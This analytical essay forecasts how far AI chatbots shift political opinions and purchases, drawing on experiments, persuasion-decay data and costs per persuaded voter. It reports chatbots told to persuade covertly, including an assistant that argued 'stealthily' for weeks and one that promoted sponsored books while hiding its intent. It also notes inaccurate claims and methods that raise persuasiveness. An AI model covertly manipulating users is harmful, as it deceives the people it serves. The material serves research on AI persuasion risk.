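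These results are strong, but for forecasting, the human effects matter as much as AI's lead. In this setting, even untrained online workers shifted opinions by nearly 5 points, far more than trained canvassers shift votes in a general election. Much of the 13.9 points therefore comes from having a paid participant who reads every message about a policy on which few people have firm views.

### How much the AI wrote

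The coached debaters typed 59 words per message and took nearly two minutes over each, while the AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second. To test whether length and speed affected persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the ordinary version. The estimated difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points.

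People rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about half as much, and they found it more human. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making many false claims.

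The evidence that persuasion depends on the total amount of information is stronger than the evidence that it depends on the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly restricted the AI's speed and length together, but they did not randomize the number of claims. The number of claims alone also doesn't explain the results. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better, so the debaters must have had some other strength that made up for making fewer claims.

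This is also hard to reconcile with deep canvassing, where arguments alone had no effect and the persuasion came from stories. In the typed conversations, people who said they relied on stories, shared values or attentive questions did no better than those who relied on facts. The subject may explain the difference. A voter may know little about a technical policy and welcome the facts, while a voter who dislikes immigrants has probably heard the facts before. The setting may matter too, because it is easier to cut short a stranger reciting statistics on the doorstep than to skip a paid task.

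### Adjusting for interactivity

If the amount of information explains AI's lead, interactivity may add less than it seems to. The restricted AI could still respond to everything a participant wrote, yet it lost nearly a third of its effect.

Comparisons between chatbots and fixed text are consistent with a modest effect of interactivity. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. For both models, the effect was about 7 points for the message and just over 10 for the conversation. But a conversation of several replies usually contains far more than 200 words, so this gain combines the effects of interactivity and extra information.

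The gap between conversations and one-way messages tends to shrink when the message is fuller. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, a three-minute video of a teacher did about as well as a chatbot. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) likewise found written messages about as persuasive as live exchanges with AI, and suggests that a well-built message may already contain everything that persuades. Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, gave people the same five facts about recycling or public transport in an essay or a chat. After the chat, 79 percent said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 29 percent after the essay, but the share who intended to do more about it was 29 percent in both groups. With only 14 people in each group, this is weak evidence at best. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language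 Models* found a slight advantage for interactive formats over single messages, but only four of its 12 comparisons were interactive, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The right adjustment therefore depends on where the base rate comes from:

- For a short written message or a brief ad, multiply by about 1.4 to get the effect of a full AI conversation, with a range from 1 to 1.6. This factor includes the extra information.
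- For a long article, a documentary or anything else that already makes the whole case, use 1.1, with a range from 1 to 1.3.
- For human conversation, make no adjustment for interactivity, since the base rate already includes it. A forecaster can adjust for AI's greater output instead. In the typed experiments AI was about 1.6 times as persuasive as the debaters and 1.9 times as persuasive as the canvassers.

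In the last case, multiplying and adding give very different results. Kalla and Broockman's average effect for personal contact near a general election was 0.58 points. Multiplying that by 1.9 gives about 1.1 points, while adding AI's 5.9-point lead over canvassers gives about 6.5. Multiplying is more reasonable. Party loyalty and lack of interest reduced the canvassers' effect from several points in a paid conversation to almost nothing in a campaign, and they would presumably reduce an AI's effect too.

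### How much of the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people who answered about policies, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. AI still led by 1.5 points. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

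Effects seem to fade quickly at first and more slowly afterwards. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a separate study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14 percent remained after ten months, whereas less than 0.02 percent would have remained if the effect had kept shrinking at the first month's rate. The two studies used different models and issues, but the gap is so wide that a forecaster should not assume a constant half-life. It is safer to use about 40 percent for a vote one month away and about 15 percent for one ten months away.

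### Whether repeated conversations add up

Suppose a voter discusses the carbon tax with an AI once a month for ten months, and the last conversation takes place a month before the referendum. Each conversation moves the voter 13 points in favour of the tax, and the effect then fades at the rates above. If each conversation only renews the effect of the one before, the voter will be about 5 points more favourable on referendum day. If what remains of each effect adds up in full, the shift will be around 30 points. The true figure must be well below 30 for most people, because the AI will run out of new arguments and some voters will already agree. But the range still includes both a small influence and a decisive one.

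Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, provide the best test so far. They built a general-purpose assistant, and 3,160 Americans used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against its members' existing views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

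Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings to mention basic income later had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but they were no more persuaded. However, this is a comparison of roughly two passing remarks with one. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat. Velez and colleagues have shown that occasional hints from an assistant do little, but they did not test the effect of choosing to discuss politics with a chatbot every evening.

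Other researchers have started to collect data on repeated persuasion. *Talk2AI* (2026) contains more than 30,000 messages from 770 Italian adults who talked with AI in four waves. The data may help show who becomes more receptive over time and who loses interest.

### Strangers, friends and the spoken word

Everyone in the contests between people and AI was talking to a stranger. The friend-to-friend studies suggest that a known sender can make even a standard text unusually effective, so AI that persuades better than a stranger may not persuade better than a spouse or an old friend. It is less clear whether AI can earn the same kind of trust. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.060 standard deviations on participants who had trusted the assistant beforehand and 0.021 on the others, a difference that chance could explain.

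Typing also puts people at a disadvantage. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, while people speak at around 150. An AI that speaks aloud can't go much faster than that without becoming hard to follow, so it would lose most of its advantage in output. Forecasters should therefore expect voice assistants to have a smaller lead, or none, over people persuading by phone or on the doorstep.

Physical presence seems to add little to persuasion. Among people who began a conversation, deep canvassing about transgender people had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations by phone and 0.10 in person. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing. These studies, too, involved strangers, so they don't show what a friend's presence adds.

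### Forecasts for one conversation and for a long relationship

Based on the typed experiments, a single AI conversation about the carbon tax would shift people who read the whole exchange by about 13 points immediately, 5 points a month later and 2 points by the following year. Based on deep canvassing, which took place in ordinary life, the shift would be about 3 points over several months. A reasonable forecast for referendum day is 3 points, with a range from 1 to 6, among voters who have one full conversation in the last two months of the campaign. This agrees with the estimate from mail and canvassing in ballot measures. If the parties have taken opposite sides and most voters know it, about 1 point is more likely.

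A year with an AI companion that favours the tax is much harder to forecast. Among studies with a causal design, the roommate studies are the closest match, and they suggest that most people keep their views even after months of living with someone who disagrees. But the lasting effects of single conversations could add up to a larger shift. A central estimate of 5 points among regular users, with a range from 0 to 20, would be defensible, but it rests mostly on judgment.

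Roommates influence each other, but when a liberal and a conservative share a room and each moves a little towards the other, the average opinion on campus hardly changes. An AI companion whose owner has fixed the position it takes on a tax would not move towards its users, and it would pull all of them in the same direction. It could therefore shift users' average opinion even if it influenced each of them no more than a roommate would.

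## Experiments on language models as their own reference class

Researchers can also directly measure how much a chatbot persuades people, and by late 2026 they had tested this with more than 100,000 participants. These trials form the narrowest reference class available, and a forecaster who uses them doesn't have to guess how closely a leaflet or a canvasser resembles a chatbot.

Forecasters still need the older reference classes, because most experiments on language models measure only what one short conversation does to paid participants. The results also depend on which model the researchers used, what they told it to do and what they asked participants afterwards.

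### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest set of trials is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025. It covers 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, as in the later contests between AI and people. The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

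The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions to see what made them more persuasive. The table gives the average gains in points.

| Change | Gain | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Extra training for persuasion, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Extra training for persuasion, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
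| Information about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The extra training is post-training, meaning any training after a model has learned to predict text. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 earlier conversations to build a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change a participant's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. Training a model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable benefit. Post-training made a model at most 51 percent more persuasive. The instruction to use facts made a model 27 percent more persuasive than a plain "Be as persuasive as you can".

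Larger models alone would not change a forecast much. The trend in the data implies that a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by more than that despite being about the same size, with the March 2025 version 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one. A forecaster who looked up the effect of GPT-4o without checking the version could be wrong by a third.

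Small models can also be persuasive. With the reply-scoring method, a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop did at least as well as the older GPT-4o. So forecasters shouldn't assume that the safeguards of a few large companies limit what a campaign can do.

Combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30 percent of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The inaccuracy seems to be a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. In a real campaign, opponents and journalists could point out the errors, but nobody did so in the experiments.

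### Three elections and a ballot measure

On most of those 707 issues, few people have firm views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of changing opinions about national candidates. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that, two months before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

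The effects were larger elsewhere. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, chatbots moved candidate ratings by about 10 points on average before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and opinions on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics by about 10 to 14 points.

Participants also said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The middle column of the table shows the percentage-point difference in voting intention between people who talked with the candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the rival's.

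| Candidate | Gain over the rival's chatbot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, United States | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Trump, United States | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Carney, Canada | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

These gains combine the effects of two chatbots, one arguing for each candidate, so the forecast should be lower if only one side has a chatbot. Compared with participants' answers before the conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot raised her vote by 2.1 points and the pro-Trump chatbot raised his by 1.4.

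The American chatbots also raised the stated likelihood of voting among supporters of the candidate they promoted, by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale for Harris and 2.6 for Trump. They had no detectable effect on the other candidate's supporters. Most participants had already said they were certain to vote, so the gain came mainly from the minority who hadn't. Lin and colleagues recorded only intentions, and people often say they will vote and then don't.

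A forecaster could have predicted much of this pattern from the older research on campaign contact alone, because mail and canvassing also work better on ballot measures than on presidential candidates. It would have been less useful for predicting the size of the effects. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* puts the 3.9-point shift at roughly four times the average effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020.

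About a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a researcher's summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, close to the 36 to 42 percent that Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o. At those rates, the 3.9 points among Trump voters would shrink to between 1.3 and 1.6, and the 10 to 14 points on psychedelics to between 3 and 6. For a referendum, the remaining effect in the direct trials would therefore be close to the 3-point average from mail and canvassing on ballot measures, at least for people who finish a conversation.

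### Two tests against campaign ads

Lin's experiments differ from those on the 2016 and 2020 ads in their participants, questions and settings. A group based at Yale University made more direct comparisons in two papers. The first, published by Chen and colleagues in May 2025, also contains the immigration experiment with the teacher's video. In the second, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (March 2026), Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models.

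| Published | Models | Human message | Policy | Increase in share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three-minute video of a teacher | College tuition for immigrants | About 13 points for each |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds | Immigration, transgender rights, minimum wage | No detectable difference |
| 2026 | Four models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Video of 30 to 60 seconds | College tuition for immigrants | Chatbots 20.3, video 13.5 |
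| 2026 | The same four | Ad effect borrowed from the 2025 paper | Against a higher minimum wage | Chatbots 13.6, ad 5.9 |

In 2025 the chatbots had no advantage. The short ads in the second experiment did slightly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the five-point agreement scale, and the effect of the teacher's video lasted about as well as the chatbot's. In the second paper, however, the chatbots were ahead by about seven points.

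The minimum wage comparison is the weaker half of that result. Because of a technical fault, participants who should have seen the ad saw a blank page, so Chen, Kalla and Le counted them in the control group. They instead used the ad's effect from the 2025 experiment, which was 9.7 points. The participants in the two experiments differed slightly, so the researchers gave more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones, which lowered the estimate to 5.9 points.

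Reweighting can correct for differences in traits that the researchers measured, such as party or age, but not for anything else that changed between the experiments. Using the original 9.7 points instead of the reweighted figure would cut the chatbots' lead on the minimum wage from 7.7 points to 3.9. That lead would still be a little larger than chance would usually produce, but a forecaster should rely mainly on the immigration result, where one experiment tested both messages.

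### How quickly a base rate ages

A forecaster in May 2025 had good evidence that chatbots were about as persuasive as ads, but that conclusion was out of date within a year. Developers replace models faster than researchers can test them. A new generation came out soon after the 2026 paper's first experiment began, so the researchers ran a second in November 2025 with 6,157 people.

Chen, Kalla and Le changed the instructions as well as the models, although they credit the whole improvement to more capable models. In 2025 the Yale group told its chatbots to listen actively, build rapport and show compassion, following the training materials for deep canvassing. In the new experiments, it told them either simply to persuade or to use information. The chatbots' side of a typical conversation grew from under 300 words to more than 600. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that a deep canvassing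 prompt made models less persuasive than a plain one, so part of the improvement may come from dropping the deep canvassing instructions.

The November experiment gives a partial check because it included Grok 4 again. On the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet 4 led Grok 4 by 3.2 points in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led it by 6.0 points in November. That fits the idea that newer models persuade better, but the larger lead could also be due to chance or to the November chatbots always arguing against the participant's view.

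Advice about how to make a model persuasive can become outdated too. The instruction to use facts and evidence, the most persuasive of eight in the *Science* experiments, gave no overall advantage in either of the 2026 paper's experiments. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0.

Each base rate for AI persuasion needs a date, the model's exact version and the instructions the model received. Forecasters should start from the most recent tests and allow more room for error above the estimate than below it. They shouldn't assume that AI's lead over ads will keep growing by seven points a year, since that figure comes from only two Yale papers and several things changed between them.

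### Older models in a newer summary

Even a recent review can describe old models. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, which appeared in December 2025, found no significant difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of LLMs (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and some of the studies used GPT-3.

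Two of the meta-analysis's 12 comparisons came from the 2025 Yale paper and account for nearly half of its 17,422 participants. A forecaster who treats the Yale result and the meta-analysis as separate evidence will therefore count much of the same data twice.

The results also varied widely between studies. A statistical model that combined the type of LLM, the format and the subject explained 82 percent of this variation, but it had only 12 data points. It also implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 after accounting for the other factors, which suggests that it was fitting noise. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) likewise found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as people who had a financial incentive to persuade.

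The political scientist Lisa Argyle (2025) came to a similar view in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on the experiments by Hackenburg and Lin. She called AI "a very good, but likely not superhuman, persuader about the average political issue". She pointed out that the chatbots moved opinions by about 10 points on specific policies but less on candidates, and least in the polarized United States.

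The 2026 contests against people overturned the "not superhuman" part, at least for typed conversations between strangers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that AI led by 4.1 to 8.2 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, those leads are about 0.14 to 0.27 standard deviations, all above the top of the meta-analysis's interval. The older estimate was probably right for the models it covered.

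Argyle's point about subject matter has held up better. The opinion contests used policy questions, so they don't show that AI can now move American voters' views of a presidential candidate by 10 points.

### Signatures, donations and purchases

Campaigns usually want people to act, and a few experiments have measured action directly. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The chatbots raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

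The effect was smaller for actions that cost money. In the first experiment, the conversation raised donations to the group behind the petition by 8 pence, or 4.9 percent of the bonus that participants could give away. It also seemed to persuade people to click a button repeatedly to earn money for the group, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty. Nobody has shown similar effects on more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or volunteering for a campaign.

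Effects on attitudes also barely predicted effects on action. Across versions of the chatbot, the correlation between the gain in support for a petition and the gain in signatures was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither detectably different from zero. The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and giving information about the issue produced the fewest signatures.

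Part of the reason may be that the strategies differed so little in how many signatures they collected. All eight raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which left little variation to predict. If a campaign's chatbot aims to collect signatures, its exact strategy may therefore matter less than how many supporters will talk to it. A forecaster also shouldn't apply a multiplier from experiments on opinions, such as the 27 percent gain from using facts, to actions.

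The largest effects so far come from a study of shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to receive after the study. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others asked a chatbot for recommendations.

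| How participants chose | Chose a sponsored book | Share of suspected books that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

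In the last column, participants who noticed no bias count as zero. On the search page, 22.4 percent of people picked a sponsored book, compared with about 20 percent expected by chance, so putting these books at the top had little effect. Relative to that page, the chatbot that openly promoted them had a persuasion rate of (0.612 − 0.224) / (1 − 0.224), or 50 percent, and the one that hid its intent had a rate of about 24 percent. Both are well above the 3 to 12 percent for Fox News.

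Most of the gap probably comes from the task. These people wanted a recommendation, had no partisan attachment to any of the books and gave up little by accepting the chatbot's choice. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, roughly two thirds took the dollar. A 50 percent rate may be a fair starting point for advice on buying headphones, but it would be far too high for a vote on a carbon tax. However, a voter who asks an assistant how to vote on an obscure measure may be more like these shoppers than like someone who opens the door to a canvasser.

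The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by only 5.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Forecasters therefore shouldn't assume that a disclosure rule would remove most of the effect.

### Chatbots that nobody told to persuade

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot which side to argue. Most people who ask an assistant about politics will use one that hasn't been given such instructions, though it may still favor one side.

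Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Persuaders*, tested whether language models' political leanings influence voters, when Joe Biden was still expected to face Trump. They asked 18 models to choose between the two men 100 times each, and 16 of the models chose Biden every time. Then 695 registered voters discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The models were not told to persuade anyone, but their answers favoured Biden. A control group of 240 people wrote down their own political thoughts.

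The best-known result is that Biden's lead among those who talked with a model grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This figure compares the same people before and after the conversation, without using the control group. Participants also divided 100 points between the candidates according to how far they leaned towards each. Relative to the control group, the conversations moved this split towards Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model, which is a better base rate and considerably smaller.

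A later experiment found no effect from models that were not instructed to persuade. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers chose models that had given especially liberal or especially conservative answers in earlier tests. They told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic. Conversations lasted three minutes.

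The models that only discussed the subject had an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points. The data rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. Telling a model to argue for a side raised its effect by 10.6 points. The average effect over both kinds of conversation was 3.5 points, but that figure is unsuitable for an ordinary assistant because it came entirely from the models told to argue.

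The two studies may disagree because a model can choose a side when asked to in a survey and still give fairly balanced answers in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues also put 883 political questions from ChatGPT users to five other models, and a panel of AI judges rated 64 to 80 percent of the answers neutral. The models in Potter and colleagues' experiment were older and, when discussing two named candidates, consistently favoured one of them. Three minutes is also a short time, and some participants never typed a message.

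Counting persuasive language is a poor substitute for measuring its effect. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, 2026) found that five models used persuasive techniques, mostly logic and numbers, in almost every everyday conversation without being asked. Yet Aldahoul's natural conversations did not change people's minds, which suggests that using these techniques is not enough to persuade.

A deliberately slanted chatbot can sway people even if it seems only to be helping. In an experiment led by Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, participants played a mayor dividing a city budget and discussed their plans with a chatbot before deciding. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political* quotes her finding that people tended to mirror a biased model after only a few interactions, whatever their own party.

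The carbon tax forecast for an assistant depends mostly on whether its owner makes it take a side. If the owner doesn't, a reasonable forecast is an effect of zero to 2 points right after a conversation. If the owner tells it to argue for the tax whenever users ask about it, about 10 points is a better starting point. If it only drops hints during conversations about other things, the forecast should be near zero, since eight weeks of such hints barely changed opinions in the experiment by Velez and colleagues.

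### What the trials leave to the older classes

The trials provide little evidence about who would choose to talk to a persuasive chatbot. In the *Science* experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. In Aldahoul's experiment, however, participants waited out the timer without typing anything 391 times. All of these people had already agreed to take a survey, so neither result shows how many voters would start a conversation about carbon taxes unprompted.

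Follow-up surveys measure how much of one conversation's effect lasts, but they don't measure the effect of a year of conversations. The studies of Fox News and the boycott of the *Sun* are still better evidence on how a regular source changes its audience over several years, even though neither source was interactive.

These experiments almost never include rival persuaders. In Lin's American experiment, the two chatbots gained similar amounts of support for their candidates, so if both campaigns had used them equally, the gains would largely have cancelled out. But each participant talked with only one chatbot, and someone who had talked with both might have trusted neither.

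The closest evidence on competition is about attacks on the chatbot itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning beforehand that the model was biased against the participant's party made the conversation 28 percent less effective at correcting the misconception. At that rate, attacking a pro-tax chatbot as partisan could reduce a 10-point effect to about 7. Participants read the warning only once, while voters in a real campaign might hear it for months.

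## How many people are reached, and at what cost

A chatbot's effect on national opinion depends on how many people talk with it and how far each conversation moves them. Doubling either would raise the total effect equally, but the audience has far more room to grow. It could grow 30-fold, from 2 percent of voters to 60 percent, while no experiment has found a message 30 times as persuasive as an ordinary competent one.

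### Why exposure matters so much

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes this argument about digital content in general. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An average message with a huge audience therefore usually changes more minds than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience. The campaign ads that Hewitt and colleagues analysed fit this pattern, since even the best of 1,000 ads for the 2020 presidential race would have had only a little over twice the average effect.

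Hornik (2002) similarly concluded that the success of public health campaigns depended more on exposure than on message quality. Several large American projects, including the Stanford and Minnesota heart disease programmes, had inconsistent results, possibly because they did not reach people often enough. This evidence comes from comparing whole campaigns, and those with more exposure may also have had more money or better staff.

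Messages that reach more people can be less persuasive. *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness* (Tucker 2012) found that online video ads with a million more views were 10 percent less persuasive on average, though the extra views more than made up for this until an ad reached three to four million views. Trust can also partly substitute for the amount of content. In exploratory analyses, *How social media creators shape mass politics* found that creators who mostly avoided politics were more persuasive per video than political creators, apparently because viewers trusted them more. The political creators seemed to persuade through the amount of political content they produced.

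### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues tried to account for exposure by estimating what a campaign would pay to persuade one voter with a video ad or a chatbot. In their first experiment, the teacher's video and the chatbot each still raised support for the tuition policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. Because these effects were similar, the difference in cost per persuaded voter depends on the price of exposure and on how much of each effect would remain outside a paid survey.

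Chen and colleagues asked 17 academics and campaign practitioners what percentage of a 16-point survey effect would remain one day after people saw the video as a YouTube ad they could not skip. The 12 who replied gave answers ranging from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used 1 percent, the lowest answer, because field experiments on persuasion often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate what persuades people. This reduced their estimate of the video's lasting effect from 5 points to 0.05.

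Such ads cost $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views according to Google's data, but practitioners who had bought them during the 2024 campaign estimated $50. Chen and colleagues used the higher price. Each view then costs 5 cents and persuades 0.0005 voters, so persuading one voter costs $100. The table shows this cost for the other answers and prices.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Cost at $50 per 1,000 views | Cost at Google's prices |
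|---|---|---|
| 1% (used by Chen and colleagues) | $100 | $5.40 to $16.20 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $0.39 to $1.16 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.67 | $0.09 to $0.27 |

For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to it.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Ad on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| Ad on Meta's platforms offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
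| Prolific, a website for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots might be cheaper than video ads. That ranking depends on the assumption that 1 percent of the ads' survey effect survives. At the experts' median estimate, ads cost about $7 per persuaded voter, roughly a seventh to a tenth of the cost of chatbots. Even at the higher ad price, ads are cheaper than all three chatbot methods if more than about 2 percent of their survey effect survives.

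The comparison also treats the two methods differently, because Chen and colleagues did not discount the chatbot's effect. They acknowledged that this could favor the chatbot, since people recruited through Prolific engaged with it more than people recruited through Meta. If the chatbot's effect were only 60 percent as large, its cost would rise to between $80 and $123.

However, $7 may be too optimistic for election ads. In the cost exercise, a "persuaded voter" was someone who agreed with a tuition policy, which is easier to achieve than a changed vote. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of about six votes per $1,000 of television advertising, or $167 per vote, so a discount close to 1 percent may be realistic for well-known candidates.

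### Few people started a conversation

The recruitment results may be more useful to a forecaster than the dollar figures. The unpaid ad reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. The ad offering $1 reached 8,253 people, and 248 took the survey. The user typed nothing in 59 percent of the resulting conversations. Only 102 people made at least one statement, and 73, about 0.9 percent of those the ad reached, made at least two.

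Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid ad to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million two-statement conversations and persuade 57,000 voters. These figures may be too high, because a university ran the ads and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors. Prolific had only about 110,000 active American users, enough to persuade about 5,500 voters. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000 voters at the 1 percent discount, or 294,000 at 14 percent.

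Running the language model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so almost all of the $3.68 was spent on finding someone willing to talk. A model that cost nothing to run would reduce the total by just over 1 percent. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) predicted that the greatest impact of LLMs would be producing content cheaply and rapidly that is about as persuasive as people's own. Cheap production helps a campaign much less when its main expense is getting people's attention.

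### Choosing a survey-to-field discount

The 14 percent summarizes 12 opinions about one video, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a measured constant. It also already includes a day of decay, so Chen and colleagues counted that day twice when they applied the discount to an effect measured a month later.

The right discount depends on whom the forecaster counts as reached. If the count includes everyone whose screen showed an ad, the discount has to allow for people who looked away. For ads about an unfamiliar policy, the experts' median of 14 percent is a reasonable starting point, with their full range as the uncertainty. If the count includes only people who typed several replies to a chatbot, the discount should be milder, because many inattentive people have already dropped out. The earlier forecast for one full conversation about the carbon tax was 3 points on referendum day, compared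 with about 5 points a month after the typed experiments, which implies that about 60 percent of the effect survives. Applying the 14 percent as well would count inattention twice.

### AI texting in the 2026 campaign

Chen and colleagues' experience suggests that a campaign will struggle to get voters to open a chatbot. In 2026 many American campaigns used chatbots in text messages instead. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, and some try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one although he described himself as "personally pretty against AI".

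The numbers on how voters respond come from companies that sell the service. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation per 100 texts. He also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts, which implies that 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients have a long exchange. Both rates are close to the 0.9 percent of people who talked with Chen and colleagues' chatbot, out of those who saw the paid ad. But the company has an interest in reporting high numbers, and nobody independent has checked them. The numbers also don't measure persuasion, since a voter may keep texting because they enjoy arguing.

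No randomized test of AI texting by a campaign appears to have been published. A simple test would text a random half of a voter list and survey everybody, but the effect would be too small to detect. If 1 percent of recipients have a conversation and it moves them by 3 points, average support among recipients rises by 0.03 points, and detecting that would require surveying more than 40 million people.

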